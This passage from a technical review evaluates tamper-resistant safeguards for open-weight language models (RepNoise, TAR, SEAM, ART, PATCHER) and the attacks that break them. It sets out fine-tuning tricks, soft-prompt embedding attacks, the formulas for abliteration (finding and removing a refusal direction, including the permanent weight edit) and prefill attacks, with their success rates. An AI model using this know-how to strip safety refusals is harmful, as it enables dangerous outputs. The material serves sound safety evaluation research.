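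They tested RepNoise on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older open-weight model from Meta. They fine-tuned the model on harmful questions and answers at six attack strengths, with up to 10,000 examples, and a classifier scored its answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Without a defence, the average score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. With RepNoise, it never went above 0.13. A version without the noise term ended between 0.26 and 0.77, so most of the protection seems to come from that term. Extra refusal training gave no protection.

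Rosati and colleagues limited their claim to attackers who fine-tune the model on the same general kind of harmful data that the defence used. They also reported that fine-tuning with a high enough learning rate could still defeat the defence.

### How TAR works

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR (tampering attack resistance), a two-stage method for training a model against simulated attackers.

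The first stage, Random Mapping, resembles RepNoise. It assigns a fixed random vector to each token of hazardous text and trains the model until its activations for that token point in the same direction as the vector. Ordinary training on other text preserves the model's general ability. Random Mapping alone is about as fragile as the unlearning methods in the previous section. In a later version of the paper, Random Mapping lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it to an average of 61.6%.

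The second stage uses repeated rounds of meta-learning, which means training a model to respond in a desired way to later training.

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points along the way, measure how well the safeguard is holding up, using hazardous text that the simulated attacker did not train on.
3. Calculate which change to the weights would have made the safeguard hold up better.
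4. Apply that change to the weights from before the attack, along with a second change that protects general ability.
5. Discard the attacked copy and begin again.

Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 such rounds. In symbols, they looked for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the simulated attackers (six in the biology version). L_TR is low when the safeguard still works after the attack. L_retain is low when the model still predicts ordinary text well and its activations for that text have not drifted. The two λ constants set the balance between resistance and usefulness, and raising λ_TR increased resistance but made the model less useful.

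The third step in the list is the difficult one, because an exact calculation would have to trace how a small change in each of eight billion weights would affect all 64 steps of the attack. TAR instead treats the attack as adding a shift d to the weights, so that attack(θ) = θ + d, as if d would stay the same when θ changed slightly. It can then use the gradient at the attacked weights in place of the gradient at the original ones.

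Tamirisa and colleagues first set L_TR to the attacker's own loss with the sign reversed, but the model learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply in the first few steps, after which it came back down. They replaced this loss with entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over every possible next token. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has 128,256 tokens to choose from, so the maximum is ln(128,256), or about 11.76. With the entropy loss, the simulated attacker made no progress at any of its 64 steps, because the model it was training did little better than guess at random.

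### What the TAR paper claimed

According to the abstract of the TAR paper's first version, attackers can't remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". The evidence came from 28 test attacks, most of them 1,000 steps long and some 5,000. After these attacks, the TAR model's average WMDP-Bio accuracy was 31.3%, compared with 57.7% for a model unlearned with RMU and 70.5% for the undefended model. In one example, an attack on the TAR model made no progress in 1,000 steps, while the same attack undid LLMU in fewer than 20.

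The same paper included an early sign that RepNoise might not resist tampering well. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded against the RepNoise model 74.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. This comparison is rough because the two models had different starting points. TAR's version for refusals did only a little better, at 63.9%.

Qi and colleagues counted 20 attackers, out of 28, that fine-tuned the model on the same biology data and differed only in their settings. Two of the 28 used LoRA, and both largely broke the safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues reported this, but their headline figure was an average, which hides such failures. Suppose that 26 attacks left a model at 25% and two LoRA attacks brought it to 70%. The average would be about 28%, and a reader who saw only that figure would think the model was safe, even though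 an attacker would use LoRA.

### The same attacks with the data shuffled

Fine-tuning involves chance, mainly in the order of the training examples. A number called the random seed determines that order, so changing the seed changes the order. The code for the RepNoise tests didn't shuffle the data, so every repetition gave the same result.

Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on but otherwise kept the original code, data, settings and scoring, and attacked the published RepNoise checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). They ran each attack five times. At two of the three step sizes, the worst of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended one. The original paper's figures fell within the range of the five runs, so Rosati and colleagues had reported a real result, but one of the better ones for RepNoise.

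For TAR, Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks, again with five seeds each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised the model's WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. In the new runs, the TAR model's score started near 25% and rose above 60% in the best run of each attack, not far below the original model's 71%. The published figures were again within the range of the new ones.

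Tamirisa and colleagues later confirmed the variation and found its cause. Their code was supposed to shuffle the data, but a standard software library had replaced their chosen seeds with a default. As a result, the test attackers saw the data only in orders that the simulated attackers had also used during TAR's training, so the tests partly repeated the training.

### How many runs a test needs

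Suppose an attack removes a safeguard in 30% of runs. A tester who tries it once will see it fail 70% of the time and may report that the safeguard held. If the tester runs it five times with independent seeds, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83,

or about 83%. Nothing about the attack has improved. The attacker needs only one success, can tell which run succeeded by questioning the resulting model, and can throw the others away.

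Five runs are still not many. An attack that works 45% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing five times in a row, so five failures can't rule it out with much confidence. To be equally confident that an attack works less than 5% of the time, a tester would have to see it fail 59 times in a row. Few groups will run every attack that many times on an eight-billion-parameter model, so it makes sense to study why an attack sometimes fails, not just how often.

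The final version of the TAR paper runs each attack with three seeds and reports the mean, but a worst-case claim depends on the maximum. If two runs ended at 28% and the third at 62%, the mean would be about 39%, which would look like a partial defence even though one run reached 62%.

### A different trainer and a gentler start

Both groups had written their own programs for the fine-tuning attacks. Qi and colleagues replaced these with the widely used trainer from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and maintains software for them. With the same model, data and main settings, the attacks on RepNoise succeeded consistently and left the model as harmful as if it had no defence. The attacks on TAR also became more reliable.

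A mistake in the RepNoise code may explain part of the difference. The code calculated the loss on every token, including the filler tokens that pad short texts to a common length, so the simulated attack partly trained the model to predict filler. Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the test questions had appeared in the data used to train and attack the model. When they repeated the test with entirely separate questions, they again found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models.

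For TAR, a small change to the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the training steps at each stage of a run, was enough to make an unreliable attack reliable. One of the original attacks had succeeded on some random seeds and failed on others. Qi and colleagues used smaller steps at the start and let the steps shrink towards the end. The attack then recovered most of the model's WMDP-Bio accuracy every time, with no noticeable increase in computing. Practitioners routinely use schedules like this, and trying one requires no special knowledge of TAR.

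Qi and colleagues plotted the loss and the overall size of the gradient at every training step to find out why TAR had resisted some attacks. In those attacks, the gradient was enormous for the first few steps and the loss shot up. The researchers suspect that these huge early updates damaged the model so badly that the rest of the training could not repair it. With a gentler start, the early updates were much smaller, the spike in loss largely disappeared, and the loss fell smoothly to near zero.

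On this account, TAR left much of the knowledge in place and made the usual way of retrieving it fail. Most of the image-classifier defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke in 2018 had a similar weakness. Tamirisa and colleagues had also seen a similar fault when they tried reversing the attacker's loss. Switching to entropy fixed it for the attackers they simulated, but all of those attackers began at full step size. A few of their test attackers started with smaller steps, but for a shorter time than in the new attack.

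TAR's developers could add gentle starts to the simulation, but each fix of this kind covers only a known attack. They had already made one such fix, for an attack that trained first on one kind of text and then on another. That attack reached 58.7% against a version of TAR trained without it, and 29.7% after they included a version of the attack in the training.

### Whether the information was gone

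Both papers describe their methods as removing or unlearning harmful information. Qi and colleagues tested this claim separately by training the models on unrelated text, as Łucki and colleagues did with RMU.

Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its tendency to answer harmful questions. This is strong evidence against the claim that RepNoise had removed the harmful information, though it doesn't quite contradict the original resistance claim, which concerned training on harmful data. Fine-tuning the TAR model on the ordinary text on which its training was supposed to preserve performance also recovered much of its WMDP-Bio accuracy. In some runs, its scores on the chemistry and cybersecurity parts of WMDP recovered as well.

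The first public TAR checkpoint had a weakness that could be exploited without any training. The checkpoint scored about 25% on the standard WMDP test, which presents a bare question and compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D. Qi and colleagues then put the same questions in Llama-3's usual chat format, let the model write freely, and had GPT-4o or human readers identify the answer it chose. The checkpoint scored above 45% this way.

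Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to hazardous material mistakenly included in the text meant to preserve general ability. They cleaned the data and released a second checkpoint, which stayed near 25% in either format. All the TAR fine-tuning results above come from this second checkpoint, which Qi and colleagues used at the TAR team's request.

### What TAR did to the rest of the model

Tamirisa and colleagues note that a developer could always get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise. They checked for damage mainly with MMLU. Accuracy on subjects unrelated to biology fell from 67.3% to 54.9%, which they called a modest trade-off. Qi and colleagues ran a wider set of tests and got these results, in percent.

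| Test | What it measures | Original model | First TAR checkpoint | Second TAR checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful, informative answers | 44.2 | 27.6 | 31.6 |
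| SORRY-Bench | Compliance with harmful requests | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI | Compliance with harmful requests | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

The drop on GSM8K, from 74.4% to 4.8%, is far larger than the drop on MMLU, probably because GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, while MMLU needs only a preference among four letters. The TAR models often wrote nonsense. Their results also depended on whether the prompt began with the special marker that opens a text, and the table favors TAR because Qi and colleagues reported whichever version gave the better score.

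The last two rows show that the biology safeguard weakened the model's refusals. Both TAR checkpoints complied with more harmful requests than the original model did, perhaps because TAR training overwrote some of the earlier refusal training.

The second checkpoint also answered harmless biology questions poorly. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 basic questions and measured the perplexity of the models' answers, or how unpredictable the text was to another language model, GPT-2. Less fluent text scores higher. The original model scored 3.8, the first checkpoint 5.0 and the second 16.4. Asked what microbiology is, the second checkpoint produced a jumble of code fragments and pieces of words from several languages. The cleaner data that closed the gap in the chat format seems to have made the model worse at biology in general.

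### What the testers needed

A tester who could only chat with the model could have found the first checkpoint's leak and the garbled answers. On the second checkpoint, they would have seen WMDP-Bio accuracy stay near chance in each format and could reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Every result that overturned the claims of resistance came from retraining the model.

Access to some fine-tuning would not always have been enough either. Qi and colleagues had to run the same attack repeatedly from the same starting weights to find the variation between seeds. Changing the schedule required control of the optimiser, the program that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Explaining TAR's resistance required the loss and the gradients at each step, which someone who receives only the finished model does not see. A tester who could submit only one training job, with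 the schedule already fixed, might well have reproduced the published success, depending on the seed.

They also needed the actual checkpoints. Tamirisa and colleagues made both TAR models with the same method and settings, but changing the format of a question exposed a weakness in the first but not the second. A tester who rebuilt TAR from the paper would have been testing a third model, and the result might not have applied to the other two.

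The published code mattered almost as much as the weights. Someone with only the weights could have broken both safeguards, but could not have found the unshuffled data, the loss on filler tokens or the overlapping questions, or explained why the original tests came out so well. Qi and colleagues also consulted both teams to check that they had reproduced the methods correctly.

The original authors also had all of this access. They could have tried more seeds, another trainer or a gentler start, and Tamirisa and colleagues easily confirmed the seed problem once they knew about it. Outsiders added a reason to doubt the result. This supports requiring testers with no stake in the outcome at least as strongly as it supports requiring full weights.

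### The defence of TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted the finding on seeds and narrowed their claim. The final version of their paper uses 26 test attackers for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity, all limited to 500 steps. Average WMDP-Bio accuracy after the biology attacks is 35.2%. They report that the resistance is consistent across seeds for 500 steps against nearly all attackers but varies after that. They add that they trained TAR against attacks of only 64 steps, so resistance to 500 would still be a considerable extension.

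The narrower claim has not held up well. In the 2026 retest described in the previous section, a TAR model lasted about 500 steps only at the smallest step size. A rating that leaves out the larger step sizes would mislead most readers.

They also defend tamper resistance more generally, on the grounds that it increases the effort an attacker needs at the start. In the paper's limitations section, they say that an attacker can eventually get around the safeguard and that TAR should supplement other measures. They also disclosed the LoRA result from the start. Qi and colleagues agree that such methods may increase the effort needed in some cases, but object that the paper's security claims did not emphasise the LoRA result. Their objection seems right, because if attackers may use LoRA, which the stated threat model does not forbid, TAR had already failed by the paper's own figures before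 anyone reran the tests.

Some independent evidence suggests that TAR offers some protection. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that TAR resisted attacks that need no training substantially better than the undefended model or a rival defence called SEAM, although those attacks still drew many harmful answers from it. TAR may also help prevent fine-tuning on harmless data from accidentally restoring dangerous knowledge. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on economics texts, its accuracy in economics rose by five percentage points, while its WMDP-Bio accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, they warn that honest users whose data happens to include forbidden material could end up with a poor model.

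The safeguard probably adds little to a deliberate attacker's costs. If an attack works in 30% of runs, the attacker needs a little over three runs on average (1 ÷ 0.3). Casper and colleagues estimate that a long run costs tens of dollars, so the safeguard might add about a hundred dollars. That extra cost disappears once someone publishes a schedule that works every time.

Qi and colleagues asked for standard, comprehensive evaluations so that each group would no longer test its defence with its own attack code. *TamperBench* (2026) is one attempt to provide them. It includes new implementations of seven defences, including TAR, that other researchers can attack with shared tools. But a shared set of attacks would miss weaknesses that only a tailored attack exposes. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, raises the possibility that such weaknesses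 are common to RepNoise and related defences that try to keep a model's representations stable during harmful fine-tuning.

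## Attacks on activations and prompts that need no training

RepNoise and TAR are both designed to stop an attacker who trains the model, and the tests that broke them relied mainly on training. Someone who holds the weights can also attack with less compute, by altering the model's intermediate results while it runs or by writing the first words of its answer for it. A safeguard that works by making fine-tuning fail may do nothing against either attack.

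### Changing the numbers inside a running model

Before a language model processes a prompt, it converts each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. A chat user can only supply embeddings that belong to real tokens, but someone who runs the model can insert any numbers they like, including ones that match no token. They can also adjust those numbers gradually by following a gradient, which doesn't work with words because there is nothing halfway between two tokens.

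Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, used this freedom to attack several open-weight models. They added a few free embeddings after a harmful request and adjusted them until the model was likely to begin a compliant answer. With e for the added embeddings, x for the request, y for the answer the attacker wants and α for the step size, each step is

e ← e − α · sign(∇ₑ L(x, e; y)).

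This resembles the training step from the first section, except that it changes the input and keeps the weights fixed. When the researchers searched separately for each request, they got a harmful answer to practically every one. This overstates the success rate of a single attempt, because they counted a request as broken if any attempt during the search succeeded. In one setting, allowing only one attempt per request lowered the rate from 100% to 68.5%. They also searched for embeddings that would work on many requests at once. Embeddings found using half of the requests worked on nearly all of the other half, again counting any success during the search. The attack took less computing than fine-tuning and worked at least as well.

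An attacker can make the same kind of change deeper in the network, to the activations that pass from one layer to the next. Che and colleagues included one attack on embeddings and one on deeper activations in their comparison, and found that the success of both correlated with the success of prompt attacks.

### Removing the refusal direction

The activations at one layer are a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of those numbers. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, research from 2024 established that a single direction controls refusal in safety-trained models. Removing it, commonly called abliteration, stops a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

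Finding the direction takes no training. The attacker runs the model on requests that it refuses and on requests that it answers, records the activations h, and subtracts one average from the other:

r = (average h over refused requests) − (average h over answered requests).

Dividing r by its own length gives r̂, which has length 1. The attacker then changes every activation as the model runs:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂.

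The product r̂ · h measures how far the activation extends in the refusal direction, and the formula subtracts that much. The part of the activation at right angles to that direction stays the same. Suppose the activation had only two entries, with h = (5, 5) and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Then r̂ · h is 7, and h′ is (5 − 4.2, 5 − 5.6), or (0.8, −0.6). The new activation has no component along r̂, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

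The attacker can also make the change permanent. If part of a layer multiplies its input x by weights W, removing the direction from the result gives (I − r̂r̂ᵀ)Wx, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. So the attacker can calculate

W′ = (I − r̂r̂ᵀ)W

once, save it in place of W, and share a model that needs no special software. This is a weight-space attack, but it involves only arithmetic.

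*Minionese* describes two later studies. One found whole families of directions that can control refusal. The other separated a model's representation of harmfulness from its tendency to refuse, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found distinct directions for them, and other components of refusal remained after ablation. If testers fail to unlock a model by removing one direction, removing a different one might still work.

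### Writing the start of the answer

Prefilling is simpler still. A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the request and on everything in the answer so far. Normally the model produces the whole answer. In a prefill attack, the attacker supplies the first k tokens, and the model continues from there:

yₖ₊₁ ~ P(· | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ).

Here x is the request, the ŷ tokens are the attacker's, and P is the model's usual probability for the next token. Safety training often teaches a model to begin its reply to a harmful request with a refusal. If the reply already begins as though the model had agreed, the model is much less likely to refuse. Researchers call a safeguard that depends on the reply's first few tokens "shallow" alignment.

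In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 23 kinds of prefill on 50 models. They used 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and counted an answer as harmful only if two separate judge models agreed. For most of the large recent models, the best single kind of prefill succeeded on 74% to more than 90% of requests. With all 23 kinds available, an attacker got a harmful answer to nearly every request. The most resistant of these models, Qwen3-Next Thinking, gave harmful answers to 75%. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

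Some of this success comes from asking many times, so the researchers also sent each request the same number of times without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 83% of requests even without prefills, so prefilling explains little of the attack's success on that model. Other models refused far more consistently until prefills were added.

The success of a prefill attack depends heavily on the prefill's wording. On average, a generic expression of agreement worked on about 20% of requests, one that named the topic worked on 47%, and the most effective kind worked on 74%. Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, were sometimes harder to attack. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b complied with only 25% of requests when the prefill was in its reasoning. When the attackers left the reasoning empty and prefilled the final answer, it complied with at least 99%, but skipping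 the reasoning also made it much worse at mathematics. A prefill written specifically for that model succeeded on 92% of requests and lowered its score on the mathematics test by only about five percentage points.

The requests were mostly general questions that needed little reasoning, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. The results are therefore better evidence that these models stop refusing than that their answers would help someone build a weapon.

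### Defences that had only faced fine-tuning

Developers of tamper-resistant safeguards usually state a threat model that covers fine-tuning and little else. SEAM, a defence that Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) introduced in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, shows why this can leave a gap. It trains the model so that the gradient for harmful examples points away from the gradient for harmless ones. If g_harm and g_safe are those two gradients, SEAM lowers

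cos(g_harm, g_safe),

which is −1 when they point in exactly opposite directions. An attacker who then trains the model on harmful data also undoes its general ability, and with enough training the model collapses. Wang and colleagues give their attacker the weights and control over the training settings, but assume that the attack consists of fine-tuning. Abliteration and prefilling take no training steps, so they never set off the trap.

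In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav tried both attacks on SEAM and TAR in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They used three sets of harmful requests and had a judge model classify each answer as harmful or not. Overall, the attacks raised success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as percentages of requests that produced a harmful answer.

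| Test | Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Ordinary refusal training | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | Ordinary refusal training | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | Ordinary refusal training | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
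| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

SEAM made the model refuse more reliably when nobody attacked it, but abliteration removed nearly all of that benefit. Abliteration also left the model's general knowledge mostly intact, with the SEAM model's MMLU score falling only from 63.0% to 61.5%. Prefilling had a small effect, but this is probably an underestimate because Kuo, Smith and Yadav used one fixed, generic opening, a kind that Struppek and colleagues found to be among the least effective.

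TAR did much better than SEAM, but its figures are inconsistent. Its HarmBench rate was already 29% before any attack, so "below 10%" does not describe that case. The table gives a HarmBench rate of 33% after abliteration, while another table in the same paper gives 77% for what it describes as the same full search. In a separate experiment on BeaverTails with a different judge model, the rate for TAR was 83% instead of 26%. The rate also varied by model family, from 16% on a small Llama model to 76% on a small Gemma model. The researchers trained their own TAR models with simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, whereas the original used 64, so the results may not carry over to the checkpoints Tamirisa and colleagues released. TAR seems to offer some resistance to abliteration, but this evidence is not enough to estimate how much.

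The full success rate reflects many tries by the attacker. For the 8B model, the search covered 96 edited versions, and a request counted as broken if any version answered it. One version picked at random succeeded on only about 4% of requests against SEAM. Choosing one version by its results on a separate set of requests raised the rate to 58% on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, but only 8% on HarmBench. With ten versions chosen this way, the attacker recovered about 85% of the full success rate on average across both defences, and trying ten small edits still takes very little compute.

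*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, covers the same two attacks and three tests and reports almost the same range, 16% to 97%. It concludes that current defences "have not moved beyond shallow alignment".

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, also presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, reached a similar conclusion with different models. It covers Qwen3.5-9B, a one-billion-parameter Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers built safety into the pretraining data. One family of attacks combined a malicious system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) with prefilling, and the other removed refusal from the model's internal representations. The attacks substantially increased harmful responses, and safeguards designed to resist harmful fine-tuning remained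 brittle.

There was some reason to hope that SafeLM would hold up better than the other two. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) uses abliteration to test which pretraining choices spread safety widely through a model's representations and which leave it easy to steer away. If safety were spread widely enough, removing one direction should not remove it.

Developers who test only against fine-tuning, however thoroughly, are therefore testing too little. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends testing prompts, representations and weights before a release. The relative costs of these attacks support this recommendation, because an attacker who only wants answers will probably try a prefill or download an abliterated copy long before paying for a training run.

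### Training a model to survive abliteration

Kuo, Smith and Yadav also proposed a remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). It resembles TAR but simulates abliteration instead of fine-tuning. During training, ART calculates a refusal direction at each layer and finds the layer where removing that direction most increases the likelihood of harmful answers. It then changes the original weights so that the abliterated version is less likely to produce those answers, while a second term in the loss keeps the model giving safe refusals.

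On a small Gemma model, ART with no other defence lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%. Adding it to SEAM lowered the rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR lowered the rate from 76% to 55%. The drops for ART alone and for ART with TAR are larger than the 10% to 20% given in the paper's abstract. With ART alone, the model refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none, but adding ART to TAR reduced such refusals from 13.5% to 5%.

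These are real improvements, but an attack that works half the time is still a serious problem for a worst-case claim. The researchers also tested ART with the same abliteration procedure they had used to measure the problem. An adaptive attacker would look for directions the training had not simulated, and the work on multiple refusal directions suggests there may be many.

ART also shows that resistance to one kind of attack is a poor guide to resistance to another. On the 8B Llama model, ART alone reduced the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65% but left that of fine-tuning attacks at about 77%, the same as with no defence. Adding ART to TAR lowered the rates to 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for abliteration, the best combination in that experiment.

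### Hidden behaviour and missing knowledge

Steering can only bring out knowledge a model already has. Removing a direction from the activations adds no facts about pathogens, so if the model then answers correctly, the answer must have come from its weights. A correct answer after retraining is more ambiguous, because retraining might have revived old knowledge or taught it again.

Łucki and colleagues used this property to test unlearning. They found directions that separated the activations of an unlearned model from those of the original, then removed those directions while the unlearned model ran. The RMU model's score on WMDP-Bio rose from 29.9% to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's 64.4%. RMU had therefore left essentially all of the measured knowledge in the model, and subtraction could remove the disturbance that hid it. The model unlearned with NPO recovered only to 45.1%,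 and its MMLU score fell by more than six points.

Steering can miss knowledge that a model still has, as the NPO result shows. Steering left that model about 19 points short of the original, but fine-tuning on ten unrelated passages had brought the same model to 52.7%, so at least part of the missing knowledge was still there.

Refusal is the clearest case of a safeguard that hides a behaviour, and WMDP, the usual biology test, can miss it altogether. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two ordinary chat models the WMDP questions with and without the answer options. Llama-3.1-8B refused many of the open-ended versions but almost never refused to pick a letter. Its multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions it usually refused in open-ended form as on those it never refused. Removing the refusal direction (abliteration) barely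 changed which letters it chose. So for a model with ordinary refusal training, WMDP mostly measures knowledge, and testers need open-ended answers to tell whether abliteration works.

The two kinds of safeguard therefore need different tests. If a developer claims that a model will refuse, the tester should try to stop it refusing, starting with abliteration and prefilling. These attacks can also refute a claim that the knowledge is gone with little effort, but they can't confirm it. If the knowledge were missing, an attacker would have to supply it through further training or documents in the prompt.

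### How much access each attack needs

Prefilling requires control over the format of the output, including where the model's own writing begins. Anyone running the model locally has this control, and Struppek and colleagues note that several companies offer prefilling through their ordinary interfaces. An outside tester could therefore run much of Struppek and colleagues' study without the weights. To test a reasoning model properly, the tester would also need permission to write in its reasoning or skip it.

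Embedding and activation attacks require access to read and change the model's internal states. Searching for embeddings also requires gradients. Abliteration doesn't, because the tester only has to record activations from ordinary runs and subtract a direction from them in later runs. A remote service could support this if it let testers read and change activations. Repeating the main unlearning test by Łucki and colleagues would also require the model from before unlearning, although they developed a version that doesn't need it.

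Only the permanent edit requires the weights. It matters to someone who wants to distribute an uncensored model, but a tester who only wants to know whether such a model is possible doesn't need it. Subtracting the direction from the same activations during a run gives the same answers as building the subtraction into the weights, apart from rounding.

For these attacks, a tester could nearly match an attacker's abilities without having the model, if the service allowed enough runs and didn't restrict which layers the tester could change. But the results would not let the tester predict the effect of fine-tuning. Someone with access only to activations would have seen ART cut the success of abliteration by a third on the 8B model, but would not have learned that fine-tuning still worked as well as before.

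## Six defences under longer training and wider attack sweeps

Abliteration and prefilling got past SEAM and TAR by avoiding harmful fine-tuning, the attack those defences were built to stop. Other defences failed against harmful fine-tuning itself when it ran for longer. Zloczower and colleagues, whose study first appeared in May 2026, used ordinary fine-tuning to train defended models on harmful answers and measured them repeatedly during training. Their study might explain a gap that Casper and colleagues had already noticed. Developers often report that a defence resists thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but the best result Casper and colleagues know of from outside testers is several hundred training steps.

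### Two strategies and four kinds of loss

Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen published defences into two strategies. Twelve use anchoring, which tries to stop harmful training from making progress, so that the model stays close to its safe behaviour. The other three, including SEAM, use self-destruction, which lets harmful training proceed but makes it ruin the model. SDD (self-degraded defence), also in this group, trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that later training on real harmful answers damages its general ability to follow instructions.

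The fifteen defences also share four basic forms of loss, which the study calls templates. In the simplified versions below, the defender adjusts the released weights θ to minimise the quantity in the second column.

| Template | What the defender minimises | Example | Attacker it allows for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded perturbation | max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_safe(θ + δ) | VAA | Moves the weights by no more than ρ |
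| Scrambled representations | distance between h_θ(harmful text) and noise | RepNoise | Starts from, and stays with, the representations at release |
| Simulated attack | L_def(θ after K harmful steps) | Booster, with K = 1 | Trains for about K steps |
| Coupled gradients | cos(g_harm(θ), g_safe(θ)) | SEAM | Finds the two gradients opposed throughout |

L_safe is the loss on safe answers, δ is a small disturbance, and h_θ is the model's activations. L_def is whatever loss the defender wants to keep low after the simulated attack.

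Each template includes a simulated attack of limited size. VAA (vulnerability-aware alignment) finds the safety examples that a trial attack makes the model forget, then trains harder on those while disturbing the weights slightly. This protects the model within a distance ρ of its released weights. An attacker who takes steps of length s in one direction moves beyond that distance after ρ/s steps, and nothing in the released file prevents this.

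Booster looks one step ahead. With g for the gradient of the harmful loss and α for the length of the simulated step, it penalises the drop

L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ − αg/‖g‖) ≈ α‖g‖.

The approximation on the right holds for small α, so Booster makes the harmful loss nearly flat around the released weights, and the attacker's first steps achieve little. But the penalty reduces the slope only near those weights, and the attacker recalculates the gradient after every step. SEAM has the same problem, because it makes the two gradients point in opposite directions at the released weights, and they may no longer do so once the attacker has moved the weights.

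One response is to simulate a longer attack. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) does this with PATCHER, a defence that simulates an attack of 300 steps, records the total change δ in the weights, and trains the model to stay safe at both θ and θ + δ. It reuses each δ for many training steps to keep the long simulation practical. After fine-tuning on partly harmful data, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PATCHER gave harmful answers to 18% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 56% for one with ordinary safety training. These are averages over five seeds.

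The gain was much smaller when the attack data came from a different source. With one such dataset, the PATCHER model complied with 71% of the same requests, compared with 76% for the ordinary model. Protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. Lengthening the simulation from 50 to 300 steps helped a great deal, but adding more steps after that helped less and less.

The paper's own theory suggests why longer simulations may not be enough. PATCHER trains on an estimate of the gradient it really wants, which is the one that accounts for the attacker's whole run. If the defender simulates K steps and the attacker takes T, with K no larger than T and a small step size η, the relative error of that estimate is at most about

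η[M₁T + M₂G(T − K)].

M₁ and M₂ measure how sharply the harmful and safe losses curve, and G limits how large the harmful gradient can be relative to the safe one. Matching the attacker's length (K = T) removes the second term, but the first still grows with T. The theory therefore gives the defender less assurance the longer the attacker trains, although a looser bound doesn't prove that the error is larger.

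### Seventy-two defended runs

Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the fifteen defences: VAA, Booster, SDD, Vaccine, SAM-unlearning and CTRAP. Vaccine disturbs the model's activations during safety training, while SAM-unlearning disturbs the weights as it trains the model away from harmful answers. CTRAP simulates one harmful training step, then trains the resulting model to produce a fixed error word in ordinary conversation, so that a model that learns harmful behaviour also loses its general abilities.

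They applied each of the six defences to four open-weight models of seven or eight billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr) and attacked every defended model at three learning rates, for 72 runs. Each run used LoRA to train the model for three passes over 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs, or 3,375 steps. They also attacked the undefended models in the same way. At 21 points in each run, they saved the model and had it answer 1,000 harmful requests that were not in the attack data.

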